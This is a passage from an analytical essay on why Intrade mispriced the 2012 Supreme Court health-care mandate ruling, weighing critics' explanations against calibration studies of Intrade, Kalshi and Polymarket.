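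In principle, the mistaken television reports offer a way to separate the two. News that the court had struck down the mandate should raise insurers' shares by (1 − *p*) × *D*, so comparing that rise with the later fall would give *p*. The shares did rise on the false reports before tumbling, according to a study that Blackman (2015) quotes, which suggests that investors had not been certain of the outcome. But the correct reports appeared within seconds of the false ones, so the early prices reflect both. Goldstein describes UnitedHealth, a large insurer, dropping from $58.69 to $55.73 in those first minutes.

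*Using options to measure the full value-effect of an event* (Borochin and Golec, 2016) takes another approach, using option prices to allow for what investors had already anticipated. These prices depend on how widely investors expect a share price to swing. In *UConn Finance Professors Propose New Method to Estimate the Full Value-Effect*, the UConn School of Business's announcement of the working paper, Borochin said that their probability closely matched a prediction market's for the 2010 House vote on the law but differed considerably for the Supreme Court ruling. He thought their method was likely to be more precise, partly because options trade in high volume. The announcement does not say which estimate was higher. Stock investors were therefore also surprised by the ruling, but their level of confidence beforehand may have differed from that of Intrade's traders.

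Intrade and the stock market were not entirely independent. Insurers gained billions of dollars in market value after the oral arguments but had lost some of it by early May, when Intrade's price also slipped. Traders in both markets were following the same news, and HuffPost noted that this coverage often cited Intrade.

### The reported change of vote

Three days after the ruling, Crawford reported that Roberts had at first sided with the four other conservatives to strike down the mandate. Citing two sources who knew of the justices' deliberations, she wrote that he began drafting an opinion to that effect, became "wobbly" in May, and then resisted a month-long campaign to win him back. His opinion upholding the law circulated among the justices in early June.

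The sources were anonymous, and NPR's *Did Roberts Flip on the Health Care Decision* (2012) observed that the leak seemed designed to spoil the good reviews Roberts was getting. Still, the outline of their account has held up better than the claim that he changed his mind. In 2019 the journalist Joan Biskupic published a biography of Roberts with more detail, which the Harvard law professor Mark Tushnet examined on the blog Balkinization. By her account, Roberts firmly rejected the Commerce Clause defence when the justices first discussed the case, but they took no vote on the taxing power. He began to explore it in mid-April and was drafting an opinion based on it by early May. Tushnet (2019), in *The Chief*, argues that this was no change of mind, because Roberts never abandoned his view of the Commerce Clause and had not previously formed one about the tax.

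Either account helps to excuse the price in early April. If Crawford is right, a majority of the justices then favored striking down the mandate, and a trader who had somehow learned this would have bought heavily at 60 and lost everything. If Tushnet is right, the deciding vote depended on a question that Roberts had not yet considered, so no research could have revealed his decision, and a price somewhere above 50 was reasonable.

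The excuse is weaker for June. Roberts had circulated his opinion by then, yet the price peaked that month, rising while the real chance that the Court would strike down the mandate was falling sharply. According to Crawford, news of his shift had spread among clerks and other staff inside the Court. ABA Journal's *Scalia Was 'Enraged' at Roberts' Switched Vote on the Health Law* quotes the journalist Jeffrey Toobin, who wrote that outraged conservatives there "started to talk". If any Intrade traders heard such talk, it had no visible effect until the price slipped in the last days. Even that slip may have a simpler explanation, because Silver publicly warned on the eve of the ruling that Intrade's traders were giving the oral arguments too much weight.

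## What the misses proved: the dispute and the wider record

David Leonhardt of the New York Times had praised Intrade in 2007. After the mandate ruling, he described a backlash against prediction markets in which mocking Intrade had become "a sign of sophistication", according to an extract in Afflictor's *The Market — The Wisdom Of Crowds — Turned Out To Be Wrong*. Critics explained the site's failures in several ways, and some of their explanations have held up better than others.

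### Traders unlike the people deciding

One explanation was that Intrade had the wrong traders. On this view, a prediction market works like a focus group and fails when its traders have little in common with the voters, jurors or judges whose decision they are predicting. Critics who kept lists of Intrade's failures could cite Michael Jackson's trial, Howard Dean's defeat in Iowa and the Republicans' loss of the Senate in 2006.

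The Senate election is a poor example. Control of the chamber depended on Virginia, where the Republican George Allen was defending his seat. *Odds Are, They’ll Know ’08 Winner* (Leonhardt, 2007) describes an election-night party at which Wolfers followed Intrade on his laptop while his guests watched television. The price of the Republicans keeping the Senate was 85 at 11:50 p.m., 65 at midnight, below 50 by about 12:25, and 37 shortly before 1 a.m. At that point a liberal activist on CNN was still telling viewers that the Republicans had held on. Allen soon conceded. The Brier score improved from 0.72 to 0.14 in little more than an hour.

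Virginians had already voted by 11:50, so traders were interpreting incomplete returns, and being more like the average Virginian would not have helped them. Television commentators made the same mistake for longer. Critics counted this contract as a failure because its price was still high so late, while Leonhardt counted it as a success because the price fell before the commentators changed their minds.

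In January 2008 traders expected Barack Obama to win the New Hampshire Democratic primary, but Hillary Clinton won. Although the traders were unlike New Hampshire Democrats, pollsters who had questioned those voters directly made the same error, so a more representative crowd might have done no better.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *When Do Prediction Markets Beat the Common Wisdom?*, thought the criticism after New Hampshire might reflect the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When an event that traders priced as unlikely happens, people remember it as a market failure, although such events should happen occasionally. The blogger who quoted him doubted that election markets add much, because good election forecasters are eager to publish their views and traders may just repeat what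 everyone has already heard. That fits New Hampshire, where traders and pollsters were both wrong.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested the criticism with trading records from Kalshi, an American exchange that the CFTC regulates. Of its election traders in 2024, 86 percent were male and half were under 30. Most of the money came from heavily Democratic areas, yet 60 percent of it backed Republicans. People who traded only once put 73 percent of their money on Kamala Harris. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to the politics of their home areas. These active traders were apparently betting on the candidates they expected to win, regardless of their own preferences.

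Kalshi's prices were also more accurate than every poll-based model in the presidential race, nationally and in the seven battleground states. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Trump won all of these contests and a market that leaned towards him for any reason would have scored well.

Traders' preferences can still matter on smaller exchanges. PredictIt, an American site, limited each trader to $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58 percent of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36 percent. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) found widespread wishful thinking in Intrade's 2012 presidential market, along with a "modestly successful" attempt to manipulate the price. Crane and Strumpf argue that such biases affect prices only when traders who care about profit have too little money to correct them, which was more likely on Intrade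 than on Kalshi.

The criticism doesn't explain the mandate miss, though. Few people think more like Supreme Court justices than their former clerks, yet the clerks and lawyers who answered the June 2012 survey also thought the mandate would probably be struck down.

### Thin markets

Leonhardt also complained that many Intrade contracts had few traders, partly because betting there legally was cumbersome, and that such markets can be slow to react to news. As rumors circulated before the ruling, he checked the price several times a day and found that it had barely moved from 75. Hanson defended the exchange in *Leonhardt Blows It*, a post on Overcoming Bias, calling the mandate market active and its subject appropriate.

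More trading does not reliably make prices more accurate. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) compared the prices of short-term sports and financial contracts on TradeSports with the outcomes. Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, did not reduce the errors and sometimes increased them. Tetlock's explanation is that limit orders, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a fixed price, can slow the price's response to news. When news breaks, better-informed traders accept offers that are now out of date, at a loss to the people who posted them. If many such offers are waiting, it takes more trading to use them up, and the price adjusts more slowly. Tetlock found that limit orders filled at times of important news did lose money on average.

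Comparisons between exchanges give mixed results. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University, which covered more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle. Prices pointed to the right outcome in 78 percent of markets on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket, a much larger exchange that runs on cryptocurrency. PredictIt did better than both with far less money, according to the paper. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets". The exchanges listed different questions, so a lower percentage may only mean harder ones.

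Crane and Strumpf avoided this problem by comparing forecasts of the same race. In the national contest, PredictIt had a Brier score of 0.219, worse than the four markets without its cap, which scored between 0.166 and 0.185. They also found one set of contracts that fits Leonhardt's complaint well. Six days before the election, Kalshi opened markets on 24 House districts, which attracted less than $250,000 in total. These markets scored 0.241, hardly better than forecasting a 50 percent chance every time, while the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192.

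Very thin markets can therefore forecast poorly, but above some modest level of trading, more money may do little to improve accuracy. Thin trading might explain why the mandate price did not react to rumors in June, but not why it stayed above 50 for three months.

### Secrets held by a few people

Leonhardt's strongest criticism was that a crowd has little wisdom to offer when only a few people hold the information. His examples were the choice of a pope or a vice president and, "arguably", a Supreme Court decision. Wolfers told him that one class of markets was "basically pointless".

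Traders seem wary of such subjects. Wolfers and Zitzewitz noted in 2004 that TradeSports' contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement had attracted very little trading, although many people were interested in the question. An outsider who bets on a retirement risks betting against someone who knows the justice's plans. But light trading doesn't show that the prices were wrong.

Hanson conceded that Intrade was unlikely to extract inside information from the Court, but replied that the alternatives were no better informed. Leonhardt had suggested combining markets with experts, and described a Twitter feed as a personal market of experts. Hanson answered that traders read Twitter too, and that people who tweet their disagreement but will not bet cannot be very confident. The second point is hasty, because Leonhardt had already observed that betting legally was cumbersome, which alone might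 have kept a confident law professor off Intrade.

Secrecy also doesn't fully explain the miss. Traders who know they lack the decisive information can still give a calibrated forecast by staying close to how often similar events happen. The mandate price was wrong because traders moved far from that rate on public evidence.

The Supreme Court reversed the lower court in 63 percent of cases over 35 terms, according to Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*. A reversal would have saved the mandate, so that rate alone implied about a 37 percent chance that the mandate would fall, close to Intrade's price of 35 on the eve of the oral arguments.

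The same study measured how much a crowd can add to the rule. Its data came from FantasySCOTUS, the free prediction game, and covered 425 cases between 2011 and 2017:

| Method | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always predict a reversal | 64.6% |
| Majority of all players | 66.4% |
| Follow the most accurate player with at least five cases | 72.8% |
| Best of 277,201 ways of selecting and weighting players | 80.8% |

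The last figure overstates the crowd's accuracy, because the researchers could identify the best method only after seeing all the results. Still, the average method beat the simple rule by about 9.5 points. Outsiders can evidently learn something about how the Court will rule, but going with the prediction of a simple majority of them is barely more accurate than always assuming a reversal.

This partly supports Hanson, who argued that traders who know less than others lose money and gradually leave, so a market is not a random crowd. But that process takes many cases. Most FantasySCOTUS players played for only one term, and a trader who joined Intrade for one famous case would have had no record to learn from.

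Oral arguments are an uncertain guide to rulings, even for people who follow the Court closely. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) contrasts two recent cases. After the argument over President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, reporters thought the justices were skeptical, and Trump lost. After the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to let police use warrants for cellphone-location records from a whole area. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search, a result that one account called "somewhat surprising".

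Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket read the oral argument correctly in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the challenge to Trump's tariffs. After the justices heard the case in November 2025, the price of a contract on a government victory fell from about 40 cents to about 25, and the government lost the following February. The price change improved the forecast's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.06. In the 2012 health-care case, oral arguments had moved Intrade's price in the wrong direction, and two cases are too few to establish which result is more typical.

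### How much one miss proves

Hanson's main defence was that Intrade, by pricing the event at 75, had made clear that it "would be wrong 1/4 of the time". Studies had consistently found such markets well calibrated, and he asked what more anyone could want.

A reader could still want evidence about court cases specifically, because most of Intrade's contracts were about other subjects, such as elections and football. The exchange could have been well calibrated overall even if its few court prices were uninformative.

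The mandate miss does not establish the opposite either. Suppose that court prices of 75 carried no information and that the real chance was always 50 percent, like a coin toss. A miss would then happen half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the prices were calibrated:

0.50 / 0.25 = 2

A miss is only twice as likely under the coin-toss theory as it is if court prices are calibrated. Someone who was 90 percent sure of calibration beforehand, with the coin toss as the only alternative, would have started with odds of 9 to 1. The miss would cut those odds to 9 to 2, leaving the person about 82 percent sure.

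A larger sample would settle the matter. Of 100 independent contracts at 75, about 75 should pay if the prices are calibrated. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

√(100 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 4.3

so a result between about 66 and 84 would be unremarkable. If the contracts were coin tosses, only about 50 would pay, far outside that range. Even 20 contracts would help, although the expected results, 15 and 10, are then close enough for chance to blur them. The contracts must be independent, however, which the four on Iraqi weapons were not.

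A list of famous misses also cannot provide an error rate. A calibrated exchange should miss on about six of every 24 contracts priced at 75, but six misses out of eight would be damning. The critics' lists leave out successes such as the 2004 presidential election, when Leonhardt says Intrade's prices correctly forecast the result in all 50 states. Those 50 results are limited evidence of accuracy, though, because many states were never in doubt and the close ones tend to move together.

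### Calibration in Intrade's early years

The best evidence on Intrade's calibration comes from Page and Clemen's *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013). They examined 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets that opened between August 2002 and February 2007, a period that includes the weapons contracts but ends well before the mandate contract opened. They grouped related markets, such as those on a single election, into 597 "competitions" and drew ten trades at random from each, so that a presidential election with tens of thousands of trades would not dominate the results. For each price from 1 to 99, they used trades at nearby prices to estimate how often the event happened.

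Prices were too close to 50. Events priced at 80 happened 87.4 percent of the time, and events priced at 20 happened 15.3 percent of the time. In political markets the figures were 92.8 and 10.9 percent. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias, because contracts on likely events are underpriced and contracts on unlikely ones are overpriced. Trading volume had no significant effect on the bias, although Page and Clemen had already removed the most thinly traded markets.

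The bias was worse when settlement was more than 100 days away, which they explain by the cost of tying up money. If traders want a 10 percent return for waiting, a buyer who pays $7.50 for a contract at 75 must expect to receive at least $8.25, so she buys only if she thinks the chance is above 82.5 percent. A seller who risks $2.50 must expect at least $2.75, so he sells only if he thinks the chance is below 72.5 percent. Traders whose estimates fall in between stay out, and more of them are would-be buyers because that range extends 7.5 points above the price but only 2.5 below it. Their absence pushes the price down towards 50. Prices below 50 are pushed up towards 50 for the same reason.

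Page and Clemen checked whether anyone could have profited from the bias. In the later half of their data, buying every contract priced above 50 and selling every contract priced below 50 would have returned 9.55 percent on average. Traders impatient enough to discount future money by 25 percent a year would have gained nothing, so the bias could persist.

### Newer markets, subject by subject

More recent exchanges have shown the same bias in political markets. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. On Kalshi, political events priced at 75 happened about 89 percent of the time, while weather events at the same price happened about 69 percent. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days before settlement but too cautious more than a month ahead. Political prices were also too cautious on Polymarket.

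The number of trades makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because thousands of people bet on the same outcome. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades covered only about 850 separate events.

Politics had the most accurate forecasts of Le's six subjects by Brier score, 0.119, despite having the poorest calibration, with an average gap of 11.7 points between price and frequency. Political prices were usually on the correct side of 50 but too close to it.

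Kalshi's own researchers have published favorable figures too. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, reports an average Brier score of about 0.09 three months before a market closed and 0.02 just before. Elections and economic indicators did best, while sports and bets on which words Trump would say did worse. The final scores are less impressive because much of the answer is often public by then. Traders could follow the vote count over an evening in 2006, but they had no partial count for the mandate ruling, which the justices announced all at once.

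These results complicate Hanson's defence. If political events priced at 75 happen about 89 percent of the time, a miss should occur about one time in nine instead of one in four. A miss would then be more than four times as likely under the coin-toss theory, and the person who started out 90 percent sure of the court prices would end up about 67 percent sure. This comparison assumes that court contracts normally behave like other political ones. Neither study provides a way to test that assumption, because Page and Clemen sorted markets into sports, politics and everything else, and none of Le's six subjects is law.
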